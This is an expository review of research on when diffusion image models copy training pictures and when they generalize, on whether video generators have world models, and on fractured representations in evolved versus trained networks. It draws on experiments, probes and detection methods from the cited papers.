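Copying seems to depend on how much of the training goes to one picture, and duplicating the picture is only one way to increase that. The pictures that Stable Diffusion copied closely appeared 34.1 times on average in its training data, compared with 11.6 times for a random training picture. But Somepalli and colleagues also trained models on as few as 300 faces, and these models copied constantly even though the set was unlikely to contain any duplicates. They also point out that repeating every picture 1,000 times should make no difference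 if the number of training steps stays the same.

The way a program encodes the prompt can also contribute. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, examined Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns every prompt into 77 vectors and fills any unused places by repeating the marker that ends the text. The text encoder learned to summarize the whole caption in that marker's vector, so when a prompt is short, the image network receives many near-copies of the same summary. All the memorized prompts that earlier researchers had reported were shorter than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 near-copies.

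Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably produced copies. Blanking the vectors for the prompt's own words left the pictures largely unchanged, but blanking all the other vectors ruined them. When they filled the empty places with exclamation marks and blanked the end marker, most of the copying stopped and picture quality did not drop.

Exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which doesn't repeat the end marker. But *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) notes that newer models also generally learn from data with fewer duplicates, so comparing versions can't separate the effects of the two changes. The experiments within version 1.4 are better evidence, though they explain only how a prompt calls up a stored picture so reliably, not how the network stores it.

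### Storing pictures or storing patterns

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied storage in a network simple enough to analyze mathematically. Their denoising autoencoder has two layers. One turns a noisy picture y into a list of activations h, and the other uses the activations to estimate the clean picture x̂:

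h = max(0, W₁ᵀy)

x̂ = W₂h

Each column of W₁ acts as a template. A neuron's activation is the dot product of its template with the noisy picture, or zero if that product is negative. The neuron adds the matching column of W₂ to the output. Training minimizes the squared error of the estimate plus a small penalty on large weights. In the solutions Zhang and colleagues found, W₁ and W₂ are equal.

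If the network has at least as many neurons as there are training pictures, each picture can have a neuron to itself. The template for picture xᵢ is then the picture multiplied by a constant rᵢ. Ignoring the penalty on weights,

rᵢ = 1/√(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²)

where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the picture as a vector and σ is the noise level. Given a noisy version of xᵢ, only that neuron responds, and the output is approximately

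x̂ ≈ xᵢ · ‖xᵢ‖²/(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²)

This is the stored picture, slightly faded. Given an unfamiliar picture, such a network still produces something that looks like its training data.

A network with far more training pictures than neurons cannot store each picture separately. Instead, a group of neurons learns the main directions in which a cluster of similar pictures extends. If the pictures have an average squared size of s along one of these directions, the network keeps a fraction s/(s + σ²) of the input in that direction, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 1, it keeps 80% where s = 4 but only 20% where s = 0.25. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, this rule removes much of it while preserving what the pictures have in common. The rule also works on pictures from the same cluster that were not in the training set.

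Zhang and colleagues displayed the network's templates as images. When the network had been trained on five faces, its templates were those faces, but after training on 10,000 they showed general facial patterns.

When the training data contains many copies of one picture, a model both memorizes and generalizes. The copies form a cluster with no variation, so a single neuron can store the picture, while the other neurons learn general patterns from the rest of the data. This could explain how Stable Diffusion stored the Lotz portrait but could still draw new faces.

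### One large activation or many moderate ones

The two kinds of storage produce different activations. As an invented example, take a picture of length 10 with almost no noise, and a network with eight neurons. If one neuron stores the picture, its activation is about 100/10 = 10 and the others are zero:

(10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

If all eight neurons represent general patterns, the activations might be

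(6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1)

The squares add up to 100 in both lists, because the templates capture the whole picture either way. But the standard deviation is 3.3 in the first list and 1.9 in the second. Zhang and colleagues call the first representation spiky and the second balanced.

They found the same contrast in much larger image models and used it to detect copies. Their program adds a little noise to a finished picture, runs it through the network without a prompt, and computes the standard deviation of the activations in one layer. A high value indicates a memorized picture. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random memorized picture scores higher than a random new one.

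| Model and training data | AUROC | Copies detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LAION | 0.987 | 96.1% |
| DiT-L/4, ImageNet | 0.995 | 91.2% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98.4% |

On Stable Diffusion, an existing method that needs the original prompt did about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.986. The new detector's main advantage is that it needs only the picture and access to the network.

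The test was easier than real use would be. For the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models, Zhang and colleagues labeled pictures as memorized if their similarity to a training picture was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and left out those in between. Half of the test pictures were copies. If only one picture in 1,000 were a copy, a detector with the Stable Diffusion figures would be right about one in every eleven times it flagged a picture as a copy.

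Zhang and colleagues also generated 100 pictures in a given style, averaged the activations, and added a multiple of that average to Stable Diffusion's activations as it produced another picture. As they increased the multiple, new pictures gradually took on the style, while memorized pictures barely changed at first and then changed abruptly.

We would expect an abrupt change if a single large activation dominates until something outweighs it. However, the test compared example pictures without measuring the rate of change. The prompt also remained in place, and a prompt that pulls strongly towards one training picture might cause the same resistance whether or not the activations are spiky. Repeating the test with Kim and No's altered padding would help distinguish the two explanations.

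### From two layers to a full image model

The mathematical results depend on assumptions that real photographs don't satisfy. Zhang and colleagues assume that the pictures form compact clusters, and that the average pictures of any two clusters have a negative dot product. The second condition gets harder to meet as the number of clusters grows. With 1,000 clusters, the cosines between the averages can't all be below about −0.001, so at least two of the averages must be almost perpendicular.

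The 10,000 faces didn't meet this condition, but the network still learned general patterns from them. When the pictures in a small training set overlapped, the templates became combinations of training pictures instead of single ones. The theorem shows that these solutions exist as local minima, where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, but it doesn't show that training must reach them. Training did reach them with several optimizers and random starting points.

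The theory also considers one noise level at a time, while an image model works through many. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the levels that matter most. They trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and another on all 50,000. An output counted as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, 92.2% of the outputs from the model trained on 1,000 pictures were copies, and none from the other model were.

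The researchers then swapped the two networks during part of generation. At medium noise levels, swapping in the network trained on 50,000 pictures cut copying from 92.2% to zero, and the opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping them only at high or low noise made almost no difference.

Dodson and colleagues explain this by what the network can learn at each noise level. At high noise, many training pictures could have produced the same input, so the best estimate is a blend of them. At low noise, the network learns about only a tiny region around each training picture, and most other inputs fall outside all of these regions. At medium noise, the regions are large enough to include other inputs, but one training picture is still clearly the best match.

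In a full-size model, a memorized picture probably isn't stored in a single neuron. Other researchers had tried to remove memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion by deleting the few weights that seemed responsible. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that this stopped the original prompt from producing the copy, but slightly different prompt vectors often brought the picture back. Different inputs that led to the same copy also produced different internal activity. The detector can still work because it measures how uneven the activations are, regardless of which neurons are active.

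### Do models trained on different pictures agree?

If a network has learned general patterns, it shouldn't matter much which examples it learned them from. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) by training pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face pictures. They varied the size of each set from one picture to 100,000 and gave both networks in a pair the same starting noise.

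With up to 100 training pictures, each of the two networks reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled any picture in either set. The architecture was the same throughout, so whether a network copies depends heavily on how much data it is trained on.

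Zhang and colleagues' theory helps explain the agreement. Two large samples of faces have almost the same averages and main directions of variation, so networks that store these statistics end up with nearly the same weights. Networks that store individual pictures each store different ones, so their weights have no such reason to match.

This test is strong evidence against copying, because two networks can't both produce the same training picture if only one of them has seen it. But the networks can agree and still be wrong, since two networks that both tend to draw trousers with three legs would pass the test.

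Kadkhodaie and colleagues make this distinction themselves and give an example of a shared bias. They trained networks on artificial pictures for which they knew what the best denoiser should do. The networks came close to this but kept some wave-like patterns that the best denoiser would have removed. Networks trained on photographs use similar patterns, so the architecture or training method seems to bias networks toward these patterns even where they don't help.

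### Between copying and new pictures

The distorted faces at 1,000 pictures fall between clean copies and fully new images. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) explains this stage with the theory of associative memory, which describes how networks recover a stored pattern from a damaged version.

In the classic example, the Hopfield network, each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a valley in an energy function. The network changes its state step by step, lowering the energy until it reaches the bottom of a valley. All the states that lead to the same bottom make up its basin of attraction. If the network stores too many patterns, valleys form that don't match any of them. Physicists call these spurious states and long regarded them as a defect.

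The ideal denoiser, which would only reproduce its training pictures, has an energy of the same form as a modern associative memory. At noise variance v, the energy of a noisy picture y is

E(y) = −2v log Σᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2v)

Suppose the training set has two pictures of one pixel each, with values −1 and 1. If the noise variance v is at least 1, the energy has a single valley at 0, which matches neither picture. Below 1, it has two valleys, which approach −1 and 1 as the noise disappears. Generation ends with almost no noise, so the ideal denoiser would finish at a training picture. If a real network finishes at a spurious state instead, it must have departed from that ideal.

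To look for such states, Pham trained diffusion models on 38 different amounts of data from each of four picture collections. From each model, Pham generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on and sorted them by their duplicates:

- A memorized picture closely matches a training picture.
- A spurious picture matches another generated picture but no training picture.
- A generalized picture matches neither.

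As the training set grew, generalized pictures replaced memorized ones, and spurious pictures were most common during the transition. Wider networks could memorize more pictures, so their transition came at larger training set sizes. One spurious picture, which the model produced repeatedly, was a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set had many shirts with two sleeves or none, but not this one. Pham suggests that models may build such pictures by recombining local features, as in the patch mosaics described earlier.

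Pham also measured the basins by adding noise to generated pictures and checking how much noise the model could remove while still returning to the same picture. Memorized pictures generally had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, while generalized pictures had almost none. This supports the three categories without relying on duplicates. The shape of the energy near each picture separated the categories well for handwritten digits and churches, but the categories overlapped heavily on CIFAR-10. For Stable Diffusion, Pham examined only a few handpicked candidates.

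*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a review that Pham co-wrote, presents generalization as a failure to store every training picture. That describes when new pictures appear, but it leaves much of their content unexplained. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on different pictures, yet with enough data both produced nearly the same new ones. The networks must have learned something that the two training sets shared.

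### Estimating variety from duplicates

Duplicates among generated pictures can also show how many different pictures a model can make. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) introduced this test for GANs, then the leading image generators. GANs are prone to mode collapse, where they produce only a narrow range of outputs.

The test uses the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. If a model chooses evenly among N pictures, the probability of at least one duplicate in a batch of s is approximately

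P = 1 − exp(−s²/2N)

Setting P to 50% gives N ≈ 0.72s², and Arora and Zhang use s² as a rough estimate of N. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks them for duplicates. Arora and Zhang repeat this with new batches.

For two GANs trained on faces, batches of about 400 pictures contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that each GAN can produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, or 115,000 by a more exact formula, fewer than the roughly 200,000 pictures in the training set. Batches of 640 from these GANs had a 90% chance of containing a duplicate, which gives a broadly similar estimate of about 89,000 faces by the exact formula. A GAN with a different design needed batches of 1,000 to reach a 50% chance of a duplicate, which suggests up to a million faces.

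The variety of a model's output can differ greatly between subjects. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 had to generate only 50 pictures of cars to produce a duplicate, but 500 pictures of birds, which gives rough estimates of 2,500 distinct car pictures and 250,000 distinct bird pictures. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the GAN was repeating its own output without copying its training data.

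As *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes, the birthday theorem assumes that every picture is equally likely. Suppose a model produces one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, and the test would give an estimate of no more than about 400 distinct pictures, even though the real number is enormous. Arora and Zhang reply that producing one picture so often is itself a failure of the model, so their theorem limits only the number of pictures that make up most of the output.

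The result also depends on what a person accepts as a duplicate, since two generated pictures almost never match in every pixel. Blurry pictures are especially hard to judge. If the program misses similar pairs, it takes a larger batch to find a duplicate, and the estimate comes out too high.

By the same arithmetic, Pham's sorting can mistake spurious pictures for generalized ones. Suppose a model can produce 100,000 spurious pictures with equal probability. In a batch of 20,000 of them, each has an 18% chance of having a duplicate, so the sorting would class the other 82% as generalized. With 40,000, the chance of a duplicate rises to 33%. Pham did find more spurious pictures around the peak after doubling the number generated for CIFAR-10, although they still became rare once the training set was large.

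## Does a video model that imitates its nearest training example lack a world model?

A memorized picture matches its original almost everywhere, but a video model can imitate its training data less obviously, by continuing a new scene the way a similar training clip continued. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, found this in models trained on videos of simulated balls, and concluded that scale alone is not enough for such models to discover physical laws. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that these models have no world model at all.

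### Simulated balls

Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional physics simulator, so they knew the exact speed and size of every object and the full contents of the training data. The simulator produced three kinds of clip: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying sideways as it falls. For each kind, they trained diffusion transformers with 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips.

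In the tests, a model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then located each ball and measured its velocity:

error = average of |generated velocity − true velocity| over all balls and frames

Even the simulator's own clips of constant motion had an error of 0.010, because the program measures positions from pixels. The 310-million-parameter model, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012 on new clips within the training range. When the ball's speed or size was outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a model with about 90 million parameters, it was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

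The researchers also left gaps inside the range. When the training balls moved only at speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4, the model made balls that started at speeds in between drift towards one of those two groups of speeds, which violates the law of inertia. With a narrower gap, the model mostly kept the right speed. When the researchers removed whole blocks of speed pairs from the middle of the collision training data, the model still predicted the missing collisions well.

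The gaps in the two experiments were different, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Removing a block of pairs left every speed in the data, paired with other values, whereas the gap in constant motion removed some speeds entirely. The models seem to handle new combinations of familiar values much better than new values.

### The slow ball and the red square

Kang and colleagues trained two models on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then tested both on unfamiliar speeds of 1 to 2.5. The model trained only on balls moving from left to right made the slow balls move too fast. The other model, whose training data also included mirrored clips, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction right after the three given frames.

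The researchers suggest that the model took a mirrored clip as the closest match, but a rightward clip was closer in velocity. A ball moving right at 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward training ball and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. If the model does match cases, it must compare something else, perhaps the ball's position, which changes little over three frames at low speed. The mirrored clips clearly affected the result, but a model that had learned the law of inertia would not turn the ball around, whether or not it had trained on them.

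In another experiment, the training clips showed only red balls and blue squares. When test clips began with red squares or blue balls, the model turned the red squares into balls and the blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests. The rules "red objects are balls" and "objects keep their shape" both fit every training clip, so nothing in the training data favored the correct one.

Kang and colleagues tested other pairs of attributes against each other in the same way and found that color had the highest priority, then size, velocity, and shape. An attribute earlier in this order tends to stay fixed while a later one changes to match the training data. The amount of change varies a lot. According to the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, size shifted only slightly when it conflicted with color, while slow blue balls became much faster if all the blue balls in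 training had been fast.

The training loss may explain part of this order. Changing an object's color affects every pixel in it, but a ball and a square of the same width differ over only about 21% of the square's area. An error in shape may therefore add less to the loss than an error in color.

### New combinations of objects

Kang and colleagues also tested models on more complicated scenes where a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight types, such as bars, jars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten for testing and asked people to mark generated clips that looked physically wrong.

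| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training clips | Abnormal clips, familiar combinations | Abnormal clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set already included every pair of object types, yet two thirds of the model's clips of new combinations were abnormal. Results improved with 30 and 60 combinations, which suggests that variety helped the model learn something it could reuse. But the number of training clips also grew, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

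The 10% figure is also less decisive than it looks, because a model that adapted similar cases would improve too as the training set included more combinations. Each test combination differs from 16 others by only one object. At most nine of those 16 can be test combinations, so at least seven were in the largest training set.

Two simpler experiments make it unlikely that the model copies whole clips. In one, the training clips showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The model correctly generated both moving at once, which no training clip showed. It could have done this by joining parts of two clips, much as the patch mosaics join parts of pictures. In the other, some training clips showed two balls colliding and others showed a ball bouncing off a wall. The model correctly generated a collision followed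 by a bounce. This is harder to explain by joining clips, because the ball has to reach the wall at the speed the collision gave it.

### From imitation to "no world model"

The argument that these models lack a world model has four steps:

1. Outside the training range, the model's output drifts towards training examples instead of following the law.
2. The model therefore works by finding similar cases, not by applying a rule.
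3. A model that works from cases does not represent the state of a scene or how it changes.
4. Large video generators learn in the same way, so they have no world model either.

Kang and colleagues' experiments support the claim about drift well, at least for their own models, but drift doesn't show that a model looks up cases. Suppose a network correctly calculates that a ball is moving at 1, but has also learned that balls always move at 2.5 to 4. If it treats the three given frames as slightly unreliable, its best estimate is 2.5. The ideal denoiser discussed earlier behaves similarly, since it can only produce examples from its training data. So a model whose output matches the nearest training case may still represent the speed accurately.

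The researchers also gave a model the initial state as numbers. Outside the training range, its error was slightly higher than with frames alone. The failure may therefore come from how the model uses the speed rather than from failing to extract it from the frames. However, the numbers were also outside the training range, so the model may not have been able to use them.

A model can also work from cases and represent a state at the same time. The models generated intermediate speeds correctly when the gap was narrow, so they weren't just copying the nearest clip. They must have blended cases in some way, which requires a measure of where a new case lies between the old ones. For a moving ball, speed would be a natural measure.

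Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of the argument in *From Generation to Simulation*. They describe current world models as sampling from a learned distribution of visual patterns, whereas a physics engine solves for what happens next. But if every training clip follows a deterministic law, the opening frames determine the rest. A model that samples perfectly then gives the same answer as one that solves the equations, except possibly in situations the training data don't cover.

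A world model, as defined here, must support correct predictions in cases unlike the training examples. Kang and colleagues' models often predict correctly for new combinations but fail for unfamiliar speeds and sizes. If the right internal representation produces the correct predictions, the models are better described as having a partial world model than as having none.

### Do larger models do better?

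The argument is weakest when it generalizes from these models to large video generators. Kang and colleagues' models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and each learned from a narrow set of artificial scenes. Some open video generators now have 14 billion parameters or more, and they train on far more varied footage, so many cases outside the small models' training range may fall inside theirs. Kang and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since the improvement seemed to come from more varied training data.

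Developers rarely disclose their training data, so it is also hard to tell what is out-of-distribution for a large model. Footage of astronauts on the Moon is easy to find online, for example, so low gravity may not be new to a video generator. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, therefore use the term only for departures from everyday routine. They collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and gave video models the footage up to the moment when the accident became unavoidable, such as when a running child starts to stumble. Without further guidance, the models tended to turn the scene back into a routine action. When the prompt also described the likely accident, based only on the same footage, their videos were closer to what really happened.

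This resembles the drift towards familiar cases in the small models. It also suggests that the models can generate at least some of these accidents but don't infer them from the footage. Even a correct fall would be ambiguous if the prompt mentioned it. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of video generators as world models that an apple may fall because the model captures the physics of the scene or because the prompt describes it falling.

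Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested directly whether larger models imitate the nearest case. They asked three open video models for different physical conditions, such as gravity on the Moon or Jupiter, and calculated the gravity from the motion of the generated object. They compared two explanations for a wrong value:

single default: realized = α × requested + (1 − α) × default

nearest case: realized = min(requested, edge of the familiar range)

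Here α measures how closely the model follows the request. Neither formula predicted the results. With one random seed, CogVideoX-5B produced clips with a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5, 15 or a value in between. With another seed, the figure was about 7.1. The clips often fitted constant acceleration very well, so the motion had the right form even though the acceleration did not depend on the requested value.

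Different seeds can reasonably give different values, because a disk on a plain background could be a marble or a beach ball, and the right speed on screen depends on which it is. But with the same seed, the disk should fall faster on Jupiter than on the Moon. The model may fail to connect the words to the motion, in which case the failure is weak evidence about how it represents gravity. When Khanbayov and Kurban instead gave one model frames that implied the gravity, it did not follow those either.

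The evidence is incomplete because only 8 of the 18 pairings of a model with a physical quantity produced enough measurable clips to compare the formulas. The seed clearly determined the result in five of those eight. The scenes were also simple drawings, which may be unfamiliar to models trained mostly on real footage, and the models were not the newest.

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including several newer ones, on 40 tasks. Their program measures relationships that don't depend on scale, such as how the distance an object falls should grow with the square of the time. Physical accuracy makes up 85% of the score and visual consistency 15%. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8 out of 100. Correct animations scored 97.5 on the physical part, so the measurements don't explain the low scores.

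Scores varied widely between tasks. All eight models scored at least 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels, but they averaged 27 on free fall. The water only has to end up level, which is a common sight, while a falling ball has to be in the right place in every frame.

Two tasks with melting ice come close to testing for imitation. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If there is a stone in the ice, the level drops, because the stone displaces less water after it sinks. Seedance scored 95.6 on the plain ice and 15 on the ice with a stone, where it got no points for physics. We would expect this from a model that repeats the familiar case, but the zero for physics could also mean that the clip didn't show the stone or the water clearly enough to measure.

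Larger models also have trouble when one physical event leads to another. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when several laws applied in turn than when a scene involved only one. In such sequences, each event has to start from the position and speed at which the previous one ended. Kang and colleagues' small model managed this for a collision followed by a bounce, but it had trained on many clips of each event in almost identical scenes.

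### Correct depth and wrong shadows

These tests measure only what a model generates. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, studied the internal activity of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on flat images without depth information. Linear probes could predict from this activity how far away each part of the scene was and which parts belonged to the main object, even early in denoising, when the picture still looked like noise to a person.

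The researchers then edited the activity so that the internal outline of the object matched one they had chosen. With the same prompt and starting noise, the object in the finished picture moved to match. The model therefore uses this representation to place the object. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* similarly found that internal activity predicts a picture's layout surprisingly well even before the first denoising step is complete.

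Generated images nevertheless contain geometric errors. In a photograph, a point on an object, its shadow and the light source lie on one straight line, as the Content Authenticity Initiative explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*. If the sun is the only light, the lines from several objects to their shadows should therefore meet at one point in the picture or be parallel. Parallel edges in the scene, such as the sides of a straight road, should likewise meet at a vanishing point.

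Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained three classifiers to distinguish generated images from photographs. One used only the perspective, one only the lines, and one only the positions of objects and their shadows, all without access to the pixels. The classifiers identified generated images more reliably than existing detectors that look for local traces. In street scenes from Adobe Firefly, they picked out shadows that pointed in inconsistent directions and lines that didn't fit the vanishing points.

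A classifier can also succeed because generators favor certain viewpoints, even if each picture is geometrically possible. The Firefly examples suggest that real geometric errors contribute, but classifier accuracy doesn't measure how common those errors are. The generators date from around 2023, so newer ones may make fewer of them.

Both findings can be true because they concern different features. Depth can be roughly right in each part of a picture without the parts agreeing exactly. If the edge of a road is off by two degrees, the depth along it hardly changes, but the edge misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by about 35 pixels. Shadows also depend on the position of the light, which Chen and colleagues' probes for depth and objects did not measure. Stable Diffusion may represent depth well and the direction of light poorly, or it may represent both well and lose precision when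 it draws the details.

### Physical quantities inside video models

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations in video models. They used clips of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They ran a diffusion model in reverse on each clip to recover the internal activity that would have produced it, then trained linear probes on that activity to tell the two kinds of clip apart. Probes on the smallest of three models, Wan-1.3B, were right 81% of the time on average. Probes on the compressed video that the models receive as input did no better than chance.

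They also used clips of flying balls from Kang and colleagues' simulator. In all three models, a linear probe could recover the ball's starting position almost perfectly. The probe explained 88% of the variation in starting velocity for Wan-1.3B and about 99% for the two larger models. Large models can therefore represent the speed of a simulated ball without being trained specifically on such clips. This doesn't show that Kang and colleagues' own models did the same, or that a model would correctly represent speeds outside the range in its training data.

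*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) cautions that a probe shows only that information is available to the probe, not that the model uses it. In Wan-1.3B, physical plausibility was easiest to read from around the 22nd of 30 blocks, but disturbing blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of the generated video most. An early disturbance affects everything that follows, so this doesn't show that the early blocks handle physics specifically.

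Probes can also pick up visual cues unrelated to physics. To check for this, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested probes on clips with altered timing and trained some probes on random labels. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this comparison found the clearest signal in V-JEPA, a model that predicts missing parts of a video in an internal representation. Esmati and colleagues got better results from the diffusion models, so the ranking seems to depend on the method.

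Kneifl and colleagues probed for exact physical quantities, not just plausibility. They simulated rolling, colliding and flying balls, added noise to the clips, and recorded the activity of three large video models. A network has to combine several frames to measure gravity, because a single position doesn't reveal acceleration. A probe could explain at most 12% of the variation in gravity from the compressed input for one moment, but 41% to 81% from the network's activity at the same place and moment. Gravity therefore meets the condition that a feature should be easier to read from the network than from its input.

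The probes for Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5 also worked in scenes they hadn't trained on, such as when a can replaced the ball or the camera moved to the side. After the researchers adjusted the scale using ten clips of the new scene, the typical probe explained 88% of the variation in Wan 2.1 and 91% in CogVideoX-1.5. In Open-Sora 2.0 it explained only 30%, down from 84% in the original scenes. A probe can therefore do well in the scenes it trained on even if the representation it reads is tied to those scenes.

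Finally, Kneifl and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity in the direction that a probe associated with rolling to the right. In all three models, this redirected left-rolling balls to the right more often than requesting the change in the prompt did. The prompt worked 30% of the time in Wan and less than 5% in the others. Pushing the activity the opposite way never reversed a ball. The models evidently use this representation of direction, but attempts to change other quantities, such as speed, did not work.

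Before a collision, a probe could also partly read the speed that a ball would have afterwards. This need not be prediction, because the models process all the frames together, so the later frames were already available in noisy form. Kneifl and colleagues stress that their probes read states and do not test whether the laws connecting those states hold inside the network.

### Telling a partial world model from a store of cases

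Kang and colleagues' slow-ball experiment would be a good place to start because its training data are known exactly. A researcher could train a probe for speed on clips with familiar speeds, check that it also works at unfamiliar speeds, and then apply it while the model generates a ball that should move at speed 1. If the probe reads 1 but the ball moves at 2.5, the network represents the correct speed but fails to use it. If the probe already reads 2.5, the model has internally replaced the unfamiliar speed with a familiar one.

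The researcher could test for dynamics by changing a speed inside the network and checking whether the predicted motion changes correctly. Suppose two equal balls approach each other at speeds of 2 and 3. After an elastic collision, each leaves with the speed the other had. If the researcher raises the network's internal value for the first ball's speed from 2 to 2.5 before the collision, the second ball should leave at 2.5, even though the researcher edited only the first. A model that only stores cases might also pass if it had stored a collision at 2.5 and 3, so the test should use pairs of speeds from a large gap in the training data.

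Researchers can also remove the training clips most like the test case and retrain the model. A model that relies on stored cases should get worse as the nearest remaining clip becomes less similar, whereas one that has learned the law should change little as long as the remaining clips still determine it. Kang and colleagues' results suggest a mixed answer, since their models could generalize across a large gap in pairs of speeds but not across a large gap in the speeds themselves. Nobody has yet combined such gaps with probes and edits in the same model.

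## Can two networks produce the same output from different representations?

A video model that moves a ball correctly might have worked out its speed or blended stored clips, and the video alone may not show which. Repeated parts of a picture raise the same problem. Suppose a network has to draw two identical eyes along a line, centered at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Let b(z) be a small symmetrical bump that peaks at z = 0 and is zero wherever z is more than 0.2 from it. Two formulas draw exactly the same line:

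one eye, used twice: b(|x| − 0.5)

two separate eyes: b(x − 0.5) + b(x + 0.5)

The formulas agree for every value of x, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. But changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the first formula moves both eyes outwards, while the same change to one term of the second moves only one eye. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found much the same difference between real networks that draw the same picture.

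### Networks that draw a single picture

These networks, called compositional pattern-producing networks, map the position of one pixel to its color:

(x, y, d) → (hue, saturation, brightness)

Here d is the pixel's distance from the center. Each network produces a single picture when it is run at every position. The picture therefore records the network's output for every input on the grid, a complete record that nobody could collect for a language model. Coloring each position by a hidden neuron's activity there gives a similar picture of that neuron.

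Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program mutated the parents' networks, changing weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections, and displayed the offspring. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue from. Visitors had no set target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead. In the ancestry of a well-known picture of a skull, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull.

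### Two skulls

Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved skull network in the layered form that gradient descent normally works on, without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

The neurons' maps differed between the two networks. In the evolved network, symmetrical maps appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network had only 24 distinct maps. The trained network's maps were a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns. None of its 12 hidden layers seemed to encode the two sides of the skull as symmetrical, and the symmetry appeared only in the output.

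The researchers also used weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, sweeps distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. The published figures show selected sweeps, which the researchers say are broadly representative. They have also released the full set.

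The same contrast appeared in two more pictures. Varying the weights of the evolved butterfly network kept the wings matching, whereas the trained network encoded the left and right wings separately. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem, and another changed the color of both the stem and the background.

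### Fracture, entanglement and copying

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places, like the trained butterfly's separate wings. A representation is entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other, like the trained apple's stem and background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps unrelated things separate. They hypothesize that training towards one fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

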